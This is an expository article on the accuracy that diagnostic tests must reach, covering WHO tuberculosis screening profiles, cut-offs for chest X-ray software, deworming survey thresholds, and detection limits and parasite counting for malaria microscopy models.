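At a prevalence of 0.25%, 10,000 people include 25 with tuberculosis. The all-round test at its minimal values would refer about 2,018 people, only 1.1% of whom would have the disease. It would find nine in ten cases, but the laboratory would do about 90 tests for each case found. At the optimal values of 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the test would refer about 523 people, 4.5% of them with tuberculosis. At a prevalence of 0.1%, none of the hypothetical tests WHO modelled could reach both goals.

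The older standard fails for the same reason. In 2014 WHO published a profile for a triage test for clinic patients, which required a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 70%. In a clinic where 10% of patients have tuberculosis, a test that just meets these minimums refers 360 of every 1,000 patients, and a quarter of those referred have the disease. For the next decade, people also applied these values to screening in the community. There, only 2.9% of those referred have tuberculosis at a prevalence of 1%, and 1.5% at a prevalence of 0.5%. The test reaches WHO's 5% goal only where prevalence is above about 1.7%.

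WHO replaced the 2014 values because screening had moved into healthier populations. In 2021 it lowered the prevalence threshold for recommending community-wide screening from 1% to 0.5%, and countries such as Uganda and Viet Nam have since run large campaigns. WHO also dropped the word "triage" from the 2025 document, reasoning that triage and screening differ only in the population. This seems slightly unfortunate, since the required accuracy depends on the population.

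The 2014 values can still suit a place where tuberculosis is common. *Evaluation of an ultra-portable X-ray system with automated interpretation* (2025) used them as its target in a Brazilian prison, where about 4% of the men screened had the disease. If a test just met the target, 11% of the men it referred would have tuberculosis, well above 5%.

### What the experts voted on

WHO based the published values on consultation as well as modelling. In late 2023 it asked about 45 experts, including laboratory scientists, programme managers and civil society representatives, to rate each proposed requirement from 1 to 5. A requirement needed 80% agreement. WHO then took public comments from 163 people and held a final meeting in March 2024.

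Two of the proposed accuracy values failed the vote. A minimum specificity of 50% for the sensitive test had 72% agreement, and a minimum sensitivity of 50% for the specific test had 68%. The experts raised both minimums to 60%.

With a specificity of 50%, the sensitive test followed by an X-ray would refer a group in which 4.9% had tuberculosis, about as close to the 5% goal as the all-round test comes. But the experts objected to the cost, so they raised the required specificity, which saves about 100 X-rays and 30 confirmatory tests for every 1,000 people screened. They changed the standard for the specific test because a sensitivity of 50% would have missed half the cases before the confirmatory test.

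Some members also thought that targeting populations with a prevalence of 0.25% was unrealistic because of the expense, but the group kept the figure as an ambition. Members disagreed more about prices than about accuracy. Only 56% accepted the proposed minimal price and 66% the optimal one. The main objection was that both were too high, and the group revised them.

Kohli and colleagues describe modelling as a novel addition to this kind of process. It shows voters how many cases and laboratory tests are at stake, and outsiders can redo the calculation with a different prevalence, as above. Without it, people voting on "60% specificity" would be judging largely by how the number sounds. But the resulting minimums depend on the two goals put into the model. A health ministry that would accept finding 50% of cases, or that wanted 10% of referred people to be ill, would get different minimums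 from the same model.

### Setting the cut-off on X-ray software

Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis scores each image from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, depending on the product. WHO has recommended such software since 2021 and approved six products in June 2025, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). Under the profile, the programme that uses the software chooses the cut-off.

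*A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) compared seven products on 3,901 adults who had gone to a clinic after coughing for at least two weeks in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda or Vietnam. At cut-offs giving 90% sensitivity, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. CAD4TB, qXR and INSIGHT CXR met the 2014 triage standard. None of the seven reached the 80% specificity that the 2025 profile requires of a test used alone, though that profile is not meant for these patients. WHO now advises that anyone with symptoms go straight to a confirmatory test.

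Accuracy varied by country and by type of patient. Setting a separate cut-off for each population improved accuracy, except for people with HIV, people aged 50 or over and people who had previously had tuberculosis. If a product gives similar scores to ill and healthy people in some group, no cut-off will make it meet the standard for that group.

Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, studied the software in a setting closer to the one WHO has in mind. They screened 52,835 people around Kampala, Uganda, with portable X-ray machines and qXR, whether or not they had symptoms. At the manufacturer's recommended cut-off of 0.5, they estimated a sensitivity of 79.1% and a specificity of 94.8%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 raised sensitivity to 89.9% and reduced specificity to 83.6%. The lower cut-off easily meets WHO's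 minimum specificity for a sensitive test and falls just short of the minimum sensitivity. It also nearly meets the stricter values for an all-round test.

These estimates depend on an assumption about people who were not tested. The researchers did not ask for sputum from the 83% or so of participants who scored below 0.1. They assumed that 0.1% of this group would have tested positive, and supported this estimate with data from another Ugandan study. If the share were 0.3%, the estimated national prevalence, sensitivity at the lower cut-off would drop from 89.9% to 74.5%, and the software would no longer pass.

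Sung and colleagues also estimated the score at which a given share of people would test positive, and found large differences by age and sex.

| Group | Score at which 1% test positive | Score at which 2% test positive |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Men aged 40 and over | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.44 | 0.89 |

Tuberculosis was about four times as common in the men as in the women, and older people more often had abnormal X-rays for other reasons. Even so, separate cut-offs helped only a little, and they matter far less than the choice between 0.5 and 0.1. At the 2% level they raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% with no loss of specificity, and at the 1% level the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

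A programme may have to set its cut-off to suit laboratory capacity before it considers accuracy. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in Tondo, a very poor and crowded district of Manila. The team could screen up to 87 people a day, but the laboratory could take only 30 samples from the software's referrals, so the software could refer at most about 35%. The team started CAD4TB at a cut-off of 25 out of 100 to match the radiologists, who had also been referring about 35%. This controlled the number of referrals but did not show that the software was choosing the same people. Within two weeks the software was referring 37.5%, and the team raised the cut-off to 28. Eight months later they raised it again, to 32.

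| Cut-off | People screened | Referred by the software | Confirmed tuberculosis, as a share of those screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 7,994 | 32.6% | 4.9% |
| 32 | 5,658 | 24.7% | 4.2% |

If the people screened in the two periods were alike, the last change missed about one more case for every twelve laboratory tests it avoided. That is a poor trade-off, because WHO's goal is for at least 5% of people referred for testing to have tuberculosis, and the rate among those no longer tested would have been higher. But the two periods may have differed in other ways, and nobody tested everyone below the cut-off. A larger Philippine project faced a similar trade-off with qXR. According to *Beyond overall accuracy* (2026), raising its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.68 would have increased the share of laboratory tests avoided from 24.9% to 41.9%, and the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%.

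A cut-off chosen for one product may not suit another. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs* (2024) compared 12 products on people from a South African survey and found that suitable cut-offs varied notably between products, and even between versions of the same product. A programme may therefore need to set its cut-off again after a software update.

The reference standard can also determine whether a product passes. *Applicability of artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection (AI–CAD) for pulmonary tuberculosis* (2024) evaluated software set to 90% sensitivity. The software's specificity was 62% against laboratory results, which fails the 2014 standard, and 84% against human readings of the same X-rays, which passes. WHO asks for laboratory confirmation where possible. This seems right, because software can agree with a radiologist and still be wrong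 about whether a patient has tuberculosis.

### Decisions about a whole community

In tuberculosis screening, each result determines what happens to one person. Programmes against intestinal worms instead give deworming tablets to all the children in an area, infected or not, and test a sample to decide how often. Under the WHO rules in force in 2021, a programme that finds at least 50% of people infected gives tablets three times a year. The frequency drops when prevalence falls below 20% and again below 10%, and the programme stops when it falls below 2%.

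*Assessment of the required performance and the development of corresponding program decision rules* (Levecke, Coffeng and colleagues, 2021) calculated how accurate a test must be for such decisions. The researchers modelled surveys of 500 people with 1,681 combinations of sensitivity and specificity, both between 60% and 100%. They set a stricter limit on the risk of cutting treatment too early (5%) than on the risk of treating more than necessary (25%), because cutting too early lets the infection return.

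The required accuracy depended heavily on the treatment threshold. At thresholds of 20% or 50% infected, every combination of sensitivity and specificity was adequate, even 60% for both. When the same test also had to work at thresholds down to 1%, only 207 combinations were adequate, all with a specificity of at least 94%. A sensitivity of 60% could still be enough if specificity was at least 99%. A survey only has to estimate how many people are infected, so the common view that sensitivity matters most when a disease becomes rare does not apply to it. That view fits a programme trying to find each remaining patient.

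Two imperfect tests can be equally useful near one threshold but not near another. Suppose one test catches every infection but has a specificity of 60%, while the other has a specificity of 100% but catches only 60% of infections. Near the 50% threshold, they are equally useful, because each produces about 15 more positives among 500 people if the infected share rises from 45% to 50%. Near the 2% threshold, the test with poor specificity gives about 200 positives if nobody is infected and about 206 if 2% are. Chance alone typically shifts that count by about 11, so the results can't be used to distinguish the two situations. The test with poor sensitivity gives 0 positives in the first situation and about 6 in the second.

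Levecke and colleagues recommend publishing the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity in pairs, as WHO later did for tuberculosis screening, rather than as separate figures. A developer who read "at least 60%" for sensitivity and "at least 94%" for specificity could build a test that met both and still led to bad decisions, because a test with a specificity of 94% needs a sensitivity of at least 86%.

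Better specificity also makes surveys smaller. With sensitivity and specificity both at 96%, a survey needs 301 people. Perfect sensitivity would reduce this to 285, but perfect specificity would reduce it to 209, so a more specific test might save enough on fieldwork to cover its extra cost.

The model assumes that the programme knows the test's sensitivity and specificity exactly and can correct for them. This is a demanding assumption near the end of a programme. If the programme believes the test's specificity is 99% but it is 97% in the field, the extra false positives alone amount to about 2% of the people surveyed, and a community with no worms left could keep receiving tablets.

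## What must a model do to diagnose malaria from a blood slide?

How accurate a tuberculosis screening test must be depends largely on how common the disease is. In malaria diagnosis, the accuracy needed also depends on how many parasites each patient has. Malaria is easy to diagnose at 50,000 parasites per microlitre (cubic millimetre) of blood and hard to diagnose at 100. A requirement for malaria therefore has to include a parasite density along with a sensitivity and a specificity.

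### Reading the slide

A technician spreads the patient's blood on a glass slide as a thick film and a thin film, then stains both with Giemsa to make parasites visible. In the thick film, the red cells have burst, leaving the parasites and white cells from a larger amount of blood packed into a small area, so a microscopist can search much more blood in the same time. The thin film is a single layer of intact red cells. It preserves the shape of the parasites and of the red cells around them, which helps to identify the species.

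Under WHO's *Microscopy examination of thick and thin blood films* (2016), the microscopist starts with the thick film and examines at least 100 fields of view at high magnification before reporting that it has no parasites. If the microscopist finds a parasite, they examine 100 more fields in case the patient has two species, then confirm the species on the thin film.

Microscopists estimate the volume of blood they have examined by counting white cells and assuming that each microlitre contains 8,000 of them. If they count five parasites alongside 400 white cells, for example, they estimate 5 ÷ 400 × 8,000, or 100 parasites per microlitre.

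Thick films are harder for software to read than thin films. *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (2026) lists red-cell debris, specks of stain and overlapping material as things a model can mistake for parasites. The parasites also lie at different depths, so a single photograph can't show all of them in focus. But thin films have a worse problem when parasites are scarce, because they require a model to examine so many cells. At 100 parasites per microlitre of blood, it would have to examine about 250,000 red cells to expect to find five parasites.

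### What clinics require

*Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis*, by Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning, puts the required limit of detection at roughly 100 parasites per microlitre, which is one parasite per 50,000 red cells, or per 80 white cells. At this density, a method should tell infected from uninfected patients in about 95% of cases. Expert microscopists routinely detect parasites at about 50 per microlitre.

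According to the paper, a model should also have a specificity of about 90%, measured per patient. A false positive can lead a clinic to give malaria drugs to someone who doesn't need them and to stop looking for the real cause of the fever.

The third requirement is to identify the species, because *Plasmodium falciparum* is much more likely to kill than the others and treatment differs between species. *P. vivax* and *P. ovale*, for instance, have dormant forms that need separate treatment. Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning found it fairly easy to separate falciparum from the rest on a thick film. Telling the others apart usually requires a thin film, unless only one of them occurs in the area. *SGMCE* (2026), which presents software that explains its species identifications on thick films, has the same limitation, because vivax, ovale and *P. malariae* are often indistinguishable on these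 films, according to WHO's reference guides. Mistaking falciparum for vivax is more dangerous than mistaking ovale for vivax, so developers should report which species their model confuses with which, not just the percentage it gets right.

Falciparum, the deadliest malaria species, is also the hardest to find on a slide. Its older parasites, which are large and distinctive, leave the circulating blood, so the slide shows mainly small young ones that look like specks. *On-Device Multi-Species Malaria Detection with Uncertainty-Calibrated Slide-Level Aggregation* (Seidu, Issah and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app for thick blood films, designed with a national health centre. The app found 67% of the falciparum parasites in the test images, compared with 82–86% for the other three species. A developer who tests mostly on vivax could therefore overestimate how well a model will do where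 falciparum is most common.

The problem is worse for devices that detect haemozoin, a pigment that builds up in parasites as they age. These devices can miss even a dense falciparum infection if all the parasites in the blood are young. Laboratory cultures contain parasites of mixed ages, so a test on cultured blood wouldn't reveal the weakness.

### The WHO test for microscopists

Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning recommend WHO's examination for senior microscopists as a target for models. WHO's *Malaria Microscopy Quality Assurance Manual* (2016) specifies 56 slides, with ten minutes for each and no reference materials. Twenty slides are negative. Another 22 (20 in an earlier version of the test) are positive, with only 80 to 200 parasites per microlitre. Of these, ten contain falciparum alone, four contain falciparum and a second species, and eight contain other species. The remaining 14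 slides test parasite counting, which matters most for monitoring drug resistance.

| Level | Score needed in both detection and species identification | Share of counts that must fall within 25% of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 90% | At least half |
| 2 | At least 80% | At least 40% |
| 3 | At least 70% | At least 30% |
| 4 | Anything lower | Anything lower |

WHO certifies only people who reach level 1 or 2, for at most three years. It advises laboratories to consider carefully whether people at level 4 should test patients unsupervised. WHO's regional office for Africa still uses the levels. In its *External Competence Assessment of Malaria Microscopists (ECAMM) Year 2026 Assessment Schedule* (2026), it offered four courses in Nairobi and told participants at the lower two levels to improve and return after a year.

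A model's score can be compared with these levels only if its test slides have similarly low parasite densities. A model that can't reliably detect infections below 500 parasites per microlitre would miss most of WHO's positive slides, but it might detect every infection in a hospital where all infected patients have more than 1,000. The hospital result would not justify calling it a "level 1" model.

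The test has other limits as a standard for models. WHO wants high-quality slides for the final assessment and keeps the poor ones for teaching, but a model in a clinic has to read poor slides too. The test also uses few slides. A model that correctly reads 18 of the 20 negative slides as negative has an apparent specificity of 90%, but its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

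Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning cite the WHO manual for their 90% specificity. This is a sensible reading of the standard, but WHO's table sets a single score for detection and doesn't strictly require 90% specificity. If all 42 slides count equally, a microscopist could wrongly call four of the 20 negative slides positive, a specificity of 80%, and still reach level 1.

### From counting objects to diagnosing a patient

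An expert can diagnose malaria from a single parasite they are sure of, but a model usually can't, because it mistakes some harmless objects for parasites on almost every slide. The usual solution is to count the suspected parasites and call the patient positive only if the count reaches a threshold.

Al Kafi, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EMFE*, show how much the results depend on the number of flagged cells required for a diagnosis. Their model labels single red cells from thin films, and it correctly labelled 95.9% of uninfected cells as uninfected. They used these labels to diagnose 150 infected and 50 uninfected people. When one flagged cell was enough for a diagnosis, the model caught every infected person but also diagnosed malaria in 43 of the 50 uninfected people, a specificity of 14%. The uninfected people had about 68 cells each in the data set, so even a 4% error rate was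 likely to produce at least one flagged cell per person. Requiring five flagged cells gave a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 86%, while requiring ten gave 87% and 100%.

Even these results come from people with many parasites, whose infections are easier to detect. In the quarter of infected people with the fewest parasites, 8.6% of the imaged cells were infected on average, over 4,000 times the proportion at 100 parasites per microlitre. A microlitre of blood holds about 5 million red cells, so an error rate of 4.1% per cell would produce about 205,000 false positives alongside those 100 parasites.

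### A rule for the cut-off and the limit of detection

Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning show how to calculate the cut-off and estimate the resulting limit of detection from two quantities, both measured separately for each patient. F is the number of false positives per microlitre of the patient's blood, and S is the share of the patient's parasites that the model finds. Developers should measure F on uninfected patients, because on an infected patient's slide a real parasite that the experts overlooked would count as a false positive.

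The cut-off comes first. If F follows a normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve), 95% of uninfected patients fall below the mean plus 1.65 standard deviations. Setting the cut-off T at that point gives a specificity of 95%:

T = mean(F) + 1.65 × sd(F)

Now take an infected patient with L parasites per microlitre. The model's count is the number of parasites it finds, L × mean(S), plus that patient's false positives. Patients with unusually clean slides are the hardest to catch, because they have few false positives to help push the count over the cut-off. At the clean end, with only 5% of patients lower, the false positives number mean(F) − 1.65 × sd(F). For such a patient just to reach the cut-off:

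L × mean(S) + mean(F) − 1.65 × sd(F) = mean(F) + 1.65 × sd(F)

The mean of F appears on both sides and cancels, leaving the limit of detection:

L = 3.3 × sd(F) ÷ mean(S)

The table applies the two formulas to four hypothetical models.

| Mean of F | Standard deviation of F | Mean of S | Cut-off T | Limit of detection L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 80% | 73 | 83 |
| 40 | 40 | 80% | 106 | 165 |
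| 40 | 40 | 100% | 106 | 132 |
| 200 | 20 | 80% | 233 | 83 |

The first model meets the requirement of 100 per microlitre and the second fails, although both make the same average number of mistakes and find the same share of parasites. The second model's mistakes simply vary more from patient to patient. It would still fail if it found every parasite, as the third row shows. The fourth model makes five times as many mistakes as the first but has the same limit, because a steady background of false positives can be subtracted. (In practice, models with a high mean tend to have a high standard deviation too.)

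A developer who tries to find more parasites, or to reduce the average number of false positives, may therefore be working on the wrong problem. At 80% sensitivity per parasite, the standard deviation of F has to be about 24 or less. Relaxing specificity to the required 90% slightly lowers the models' limits, to 73 for the first and 146 for the second.

The rule is practical because it doesn't need slides from lightly infected patients, which are hard to collect. Developers can measure S on dense infections, which have plenty of parasites to count, and F on uninfected people, whose slides need no labelling of individual parasites. Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning report that the estimate was slightly optimistic but consistently tracked how accurately their systems diagnosed patients, both in samples set aside for testing and in field trials.

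The formula is optimistic partly because it assumes every patient has the average S. The paper suggests that a more cautious developer could subtract a multiple of the standard deviation of S from its mean. If S has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in the first model and we subtract 1.65 standard deviations, the limit rises from 83 to 104, and the model no longer passes.

The estimate also needs a fair number of uninfected patients. With only 20 patients, a measured standard deviation of 20 is compatible with a true value between about 15 and 29, which puts the limit between 63 and 120. With 100 patients, the range for the limit narrows to 72 to 96, which is enough to show that the model passes if the other assumptions hold.

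### When the bell curve doesn't fit

A normal distribution would give the second model in the table 40 − 66 = −26 false positives per microlitre for its cleanest patients, which is impossible. Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning say that real data are often lopsided, with many fairly clean slides and a few very dirty ones.

Their correction replaces the mean of F with the median, the value for the middle patient, and measures the spread separately on each side of it. To get the upper standard deviation, a developer keeps only the patients above the median, mirrors them to make a symmetrical distribution, and calculates its standard deviation. The lower one works the same way. The formulas become:

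T = median(F) + 1.65 × upper sd(F)

L = 1.65 × (lower sd(F) + upper sd(F)) ÷ mean(S)

Suppose the median is 20, the lower standard deviation is 12 and the upper one is 60. The mean and the ordinary standard deviation are then both about 39, close to those of the second model. The original formulas give a cut-off of about 103, which would cause false alarms in about 8% of uninfected patients instead of the intended 5%. The corrected formulas raise the cut-off to 119 and lower the limit of detection from 160 to just under 150, but the model still fails.

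Developers can also skip the bell curve and set T at the count that 95% of uninfected patients stay below, or plot the counts and choose T by eye. Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning say that choosing by eye takes time but can give the best results in the field.

### Choosing two cut-offs together

Most models need a second cut-off, C. The model gives each object a score, and objects that score above C count as suspected parasites. Lowering C finds more parasites but also lets in more false positives, which changes F and S, and therefore T.

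The recommended procedure is to try many values of C. For each one, the developer measures F on a set of uninfected patients, sets T to give the target specificity, measures S on infected patients and calculates L. The best C is the one with the lowest L. With invented figures, the comparison might look like this:

| Score cut-off C | Mean of F | Standard deviation of F | Mean of S | T | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
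| 0.50 | 200 | 80 | 95% | 332 | 278 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 73 | 83 |
| 0.95 | 15 | 8 | 25% | 28 | 106 |

The middle setting works best. The lowest cut-off finds nearly every parasite, but the number of false positives varies too much between patients. The developer then fixes both cut-offs and measures sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data was not used to choose them.

### How much blood to examine

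The formulas so far use the expected number of parasites in each patient's sample, but in a small volume of blood the actual number varies by chance. If parasites are scattered at random, the probability that a sample contains none is e^(−density × volume), where e is about 2.718.

A model can't find parasites that aren't in the sample, so it must examine enough blood. At 100 parasites per microlitre, a sample of 0.05 microlitres contains five parasites on average, and 0.7% of patients will have none in their sample. With 0.01 microlitres, the average falls to one parasite, and 37% of patients will have none. Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning treat the larger volume, which corresponds to about 400 white cells on a thick film, as roughly the minimum for a detection limit of 100 parasites per microlitre.

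Chance limits human experts as well. *Driving down Poisson error can offset classification error in clinical tasks* (Delahunt, Mehanian and Horning, 2024) considers a microscopist who never makes a mistake and examines blood containing 500 white cells, or 0.0625 microlitres. The microscopist will see at least one parasite 95% of the time only if there are about 50 or more parasites per microlitre. This limit matches what experts achieve.

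The figure of 500 white cells has been attributed to WHO, but WHO's reading procedure is more demanding. It requires 100 fields, with 15 to 20 white cells per field considered satisfactory, for a total of 1,500 to 2,000. A perfect reader who examined that much blood would have a detection limit of roughly 12 to 16 parasites per microlitre. *Fully-automated patient-level malaria assessment on field-prepared thin blood film microscopy images* (2019) puts the number of white cells that microscopists typically examine at 500. Matching current practice is therefore much easier for a model if "practice" means what microscopists usually do rather than what WHO tells them to do.

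A model has to examine more blood than a perfect reader because it must find enough parasites to exceed the cut-off, not just one. Delahunt, Mehanian and Horning consider a model that finds 85% of parasites and whose false positive count has a standard deviation of 10 per microlitre. The simple formula gives a detection limit of 39 parasites per microlitre. Once they allow for chance, the model can reach a limit of 70 by examining 0.2 microlitres of blood. They call a limit of 50 infeasible; by their method, it would require examining about 1 microlitre, or 8,000 white cells.

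The first model in the earlier table passed with a limit of 83, but by the same calculation it would have to examine about 0.9 microlitres of blood to detect infections reliably at 100 parasites per microlitre. According to the 2019 paper, automated devices can conveniently scan 1,000 to 2,000 white cells, which is at most 0.25 microlitres. With that volume, the standard deviation of F would have to be about 16 instead of 24. This is a cautious standard, since it requires the model to catch even patients who have both an unusually clean slide and a sample that happens to contain few parasites. Still, a reported limit of detection is incomplete without the volume examined.

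Examining enough blood also takes time. The 410 test images used by Seidu and colleagues contained 511 white cells, and the phone took about ten seconds per image. If a clinic's images were similar, examining 400 white cells would take about 320 images and 55 minutes, whereas WHO allows its examinees ten minutes per slide. The health centre had asked for a way to stop early, so the app stops once it has at least three images and its density estimate is precise enough. This works for dense infections. But if the app detects nothing in the first three images, it estimates a density of zero with no apparent uncertainty, and the rule as published would let it stop after about four white cells. If a patient had 100 parasites per microlitre, that little blood would contain none about 95% of the time.

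### Why each clinic may need its own cut-off

Clinics use different stains and prepare slides differently, so the same model can have a different distribution of false positives in each. Suppose a developer sets the cut-off at 73, based on the first model's mean of 40 and standard deviation of 20. In a second clinic the standard deviation is the same, but dirtier stain raises the mean to 90. About 80% of uninfected patients there would exceed the cut-off. A local cut-off of 123 would restore specificity to 95% and keep the limit of detection at 83.

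A cut-off can also be too high for a clinic. If a third clinic has very clean slides, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, a cut-off of 73 would cause almost no false alarms, but the detection limit would be about 89 parasites per microlitre. The clinic's own cut-off of 18 would lower that limit to about 21, provided the clinic examined enough blood.

Setting a local cut-off is fairly easy, because it requires only slides from people known not to have malaria. But where false positives vary widely between patients, a higher cut-off restores specificity only by missing more light infections. Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning disagree with people who blame poor slide preparation in such cases. They argue that human microscopists read most of these dirty slides without trouble, so asking clinics for cleaner ones largely accommodates the model's limitations.

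## What does monitoring drug resistance require that diagnosis does not?

A model that diagnoses malaria only has to tell whether a patient has parasites, but one that monitors drug resistance has to count them repeatedly as treatment reduces them from tens of thousands per microlitre of blood to almost none. Health ministries use these counts to find out whether a drug is losing its effect. An error too small to change a diagnosis can make a working drug look as if it is failing, or hide the fact that a drug is failing.

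### How fast the parasites disappear

The standard treatment for falciparum malaria combines an artemisinin drug with a partner drug. The artemisinin kills most parasites within three days, and the partner drug kills the rest. In some regions, parasites at the young ring stage now survive artemisinin better, so they stay in the blood longer. WHO calls this partial resistance, because later stages remain sensitive. WHO's question-and-answer page *Malaria* (2022) reports that nearly all patients with such parasites still recover if the partner drug works. Several combinations are failing in the countries along the Mekong, where parasites also resist some partner drugs.

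Slow clearance is an early warning of resistance. According to Xinhua's *Malaria gains under pressure as disease changes and progress slows* (2026), WHO now lists 10 African countries with confirmed or suspected partial resistance, up from eight in its previous report.

To measure clearance, a clinic takes blood every few hours after the first dose and counts the parasites each time. A plot of the counts against time is a clearance curve. After an initial delay in some patients, the density falls by roughly the same percentage every hour, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The slope of the line gives the clearance half-life, the time in which the density falls by half. With only two counts, the calculation is:

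half-life = hours between the counts ÷ log₂(first density ÷ last density)

If the density falls from 10,000 to 625 in 24 hours, it has halved four times, so the half-life is 6 hours.

Countries monitor malaria drugs through therapeutic efficacy studies. According to WHO's Global Malaria Programme, staff watch patients take each dose, check the microscopy results, and verify the origin and quality of the drugs. They follow patients for 28 days, or 42 if the drug stays in the body longer. When parasites reappear, a genetic comparison shows whether the old infection has returned or the patient has caught a new one. WHO advises a country to change its treatment policy if treatment fails in at least 10% of patients.

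Without these controls, slow clearance is hard to interpret. In a Ugandan district, *Day 3 parasitemia and Plasmodium falciparum Kelch 13 mutations* found parasites in 24% of patients three days into treatment, which could indicate partial resistance. But the researchers had not confirmed that patients took their tablets, and some of the parasites might have come from new infections. They also counted parasites on only two days, too few to estimate the clearance slope reliably.

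An efficacy study therefore involves two microscopy tasks: counting the parasites in dense infections accurately in the first days, and noticing a few returning parasites in the following weeks. A model that does one well may do the other badly.

### Is five hours still the cut-off?

Researchers have long treated a half-life above 5 hours as a sign of partial resistance, and WHO's 2022 page still uses this figure in its test for genetic markers. Partial resistance comes from mutations in a parasite gene called *kelch13*. WHO accepts a mutation as a validated marker if it meets two conditions. In at least 20 patients, the mutation must be statistically associated with a half-life above 5 hours or with parasites on day 3. Laboratory experiments must also show that young parasites with the mutation survive artemisinin unusually well.

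*Understanding the global rise of artemisinin resistance*, an analysis of more than 100,000 parasite samples, also gives 5 hours. A 2025 paper, *The PfK13 G533S mutation confers artemisinin partial resistance in multiple genetic backgrounds*, gives 5.5 hours. WHO's current list of markers, *Molecular markers of antimalarial drug resistance*, describes partial resistance as delayed clearance and gives no number of hours.

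There may be no single correct cut-off for half-life. Medical Xpress (2015) reported a study in which the cut-off ranged from 3.5 hours where resistance was rare to 5.5 hours where it was common. In *Evidence of artemisinin partial resistance in northwestern Tanzania*, the median half-life was about 6 hours in infections with a *kelch13* mutation, and 3.6 or 3.9 hours in infections without one, depending on the treatment. A cut-off of 5 hours falls between these medians, but one of 3.5 hours would have labelled more than half of the unmutated infections as slow.

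WHO also sets thresholds for whole areas. According to a 2026 Kenyan study, *Spatial surveillance of Plasmodium falciparum Kelch 13 mutations reveals High-Frequency A675V*, WHO suspects partial resistance where more than 5% of infections carry a validated or candidate marker. According to slides by WHO's Charlotte Rasmussen, confirmation requires a validated marker in at least 5% of infections and evidence of delayed clearance, either from half-lives or from parasites on day 3. The Kenyan study describes confirmation slightly differently, as delayed clearance in more than 5% of patients.

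The day-3 check is popular because few clinics can draw blood every few hours. In 2015 WHO's working definition relied on it alone, and a population was suspected of resistance if more than 10% of patients still had parasites three days after starting treatment. But the result depends heavily on how many parasites a patient started with. An infection with a half-life of 6 hours halves twelve times in three days. If it starts at 10,000 parasites per microlitre, about 2 remain, which a microscopist would almost certainly miss. If it starts at 200,000, about 49 remain, and an expert has a good chance of finding them. In Tanzania, some patients with mutated parasites had none visible on day 3, while some with unmutated parasites still had visible ones.

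### Turning detections into a count

A model flags some harmless objects and misses some parasites, so the raw number of flagged objects is not a parasite count. *Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis* gives a correction that uses the same two quantities as the limit of detection, F (false positives per microlitre) and S (the share of a patient's parasites that the model finds):

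estimated density = (flagged objects per microlitre − expected F) ÷ expected S

If a model flags 8,040 objects per microlitre and normally has 40 false positives and an S of 80%, the estimate is 8,000 ÷ 0.8, or 10,000 parasites. The expected values are averages over many patients, however, and any one patient will differ from them. The paper measures the typical size of the resulting error, as a share of the true density, with this formula:

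error = sd(S) ÷ mean(S) + sd(F) ÷ (mean(S) × density)

The first term comes from variation in missed parasites and is the same at every density. The second comes from variation in false positives and shrinks as density rises, because 20 false positives add 20% to a count of 100 parasites but only 0.2% to a count of 10,000.

Diagnosis and counting therefore need different operating points. The table uses two score cut-offs from the earlier malaria example, with invented figures for how much S varies between patients.

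| Score cut-off | Mean of S | sd of S | sd of F | Error at 100 per microlitre | Error at 1,000 | Error at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95% | 4 points | 80 | 88% | 13% | 5% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 10 points | 20 | 38% | 15% | 13% |

The stricter cut-off of 0.80 worked better for diagnosis, where the hard cases have few parasites. For counting, the lower cut-off is more accurate above about 700 parasites per microlitre. It finds nearly every parasite, so the share it misses varies less from patient to patient.

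Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning suggest roughly estimating the density first, then choosing the operating point to suit it. One patient passes through the whole range of densities in a day or two, so the best setting changes partway down the clearance curve. A developer who switches settings also has to switch the expected F and S. If the developer moved from the lower cut-off to the higher one but kept the expected S at 95%, the density would seem to drop by 16% at the switch, and a half-life of 5 hours measured over a day would look like 4.8 hours.

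Two other errors affect the count. Sampling chance matters most when few parasites are left. A wrong estimate of the volume of blood examined, usually caused by miscounting white cells, changes the density estimate in proportion. Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning advise developers to count the white cells in a test set by hand, so that they can measure errors in counting white cells separately from errors in counting parasites.

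Even WHO's top-level microscopists are allowed to have up to half of their counts differ from the true value by more than 25%. WHO and the Worldwide Antimalarial Resistance Network have written separate protocols for research, including work at sites that monitor resistance. Where several readers are available, microscopy protocols include averaging their counts to reduce the error.

A 25% error in a parasite count can put a patient on the wrong side of the cut-off. Suppose an infection has a true half-life of 4.8 hours and the clinic counts parasites at the start and 24 hours later. If the second count is 25% too high, the half-life appears to be 5.1 hours. A series of counts is safer because a random error in one of them has less effect on the slope.

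### What counting errors do to the half-life

Even a large error has no effect on the half-life if it is the same proportion in every sample. If a model finds only 70% of the parasites in each of a patient's samples, it counts 7,000 instead of 10,000 at the start and 27 instead of 39 a day later. The ratio of the two counts is the same, so the slope is too. A white-cell count that is always 10% too low cancels out in the same way.

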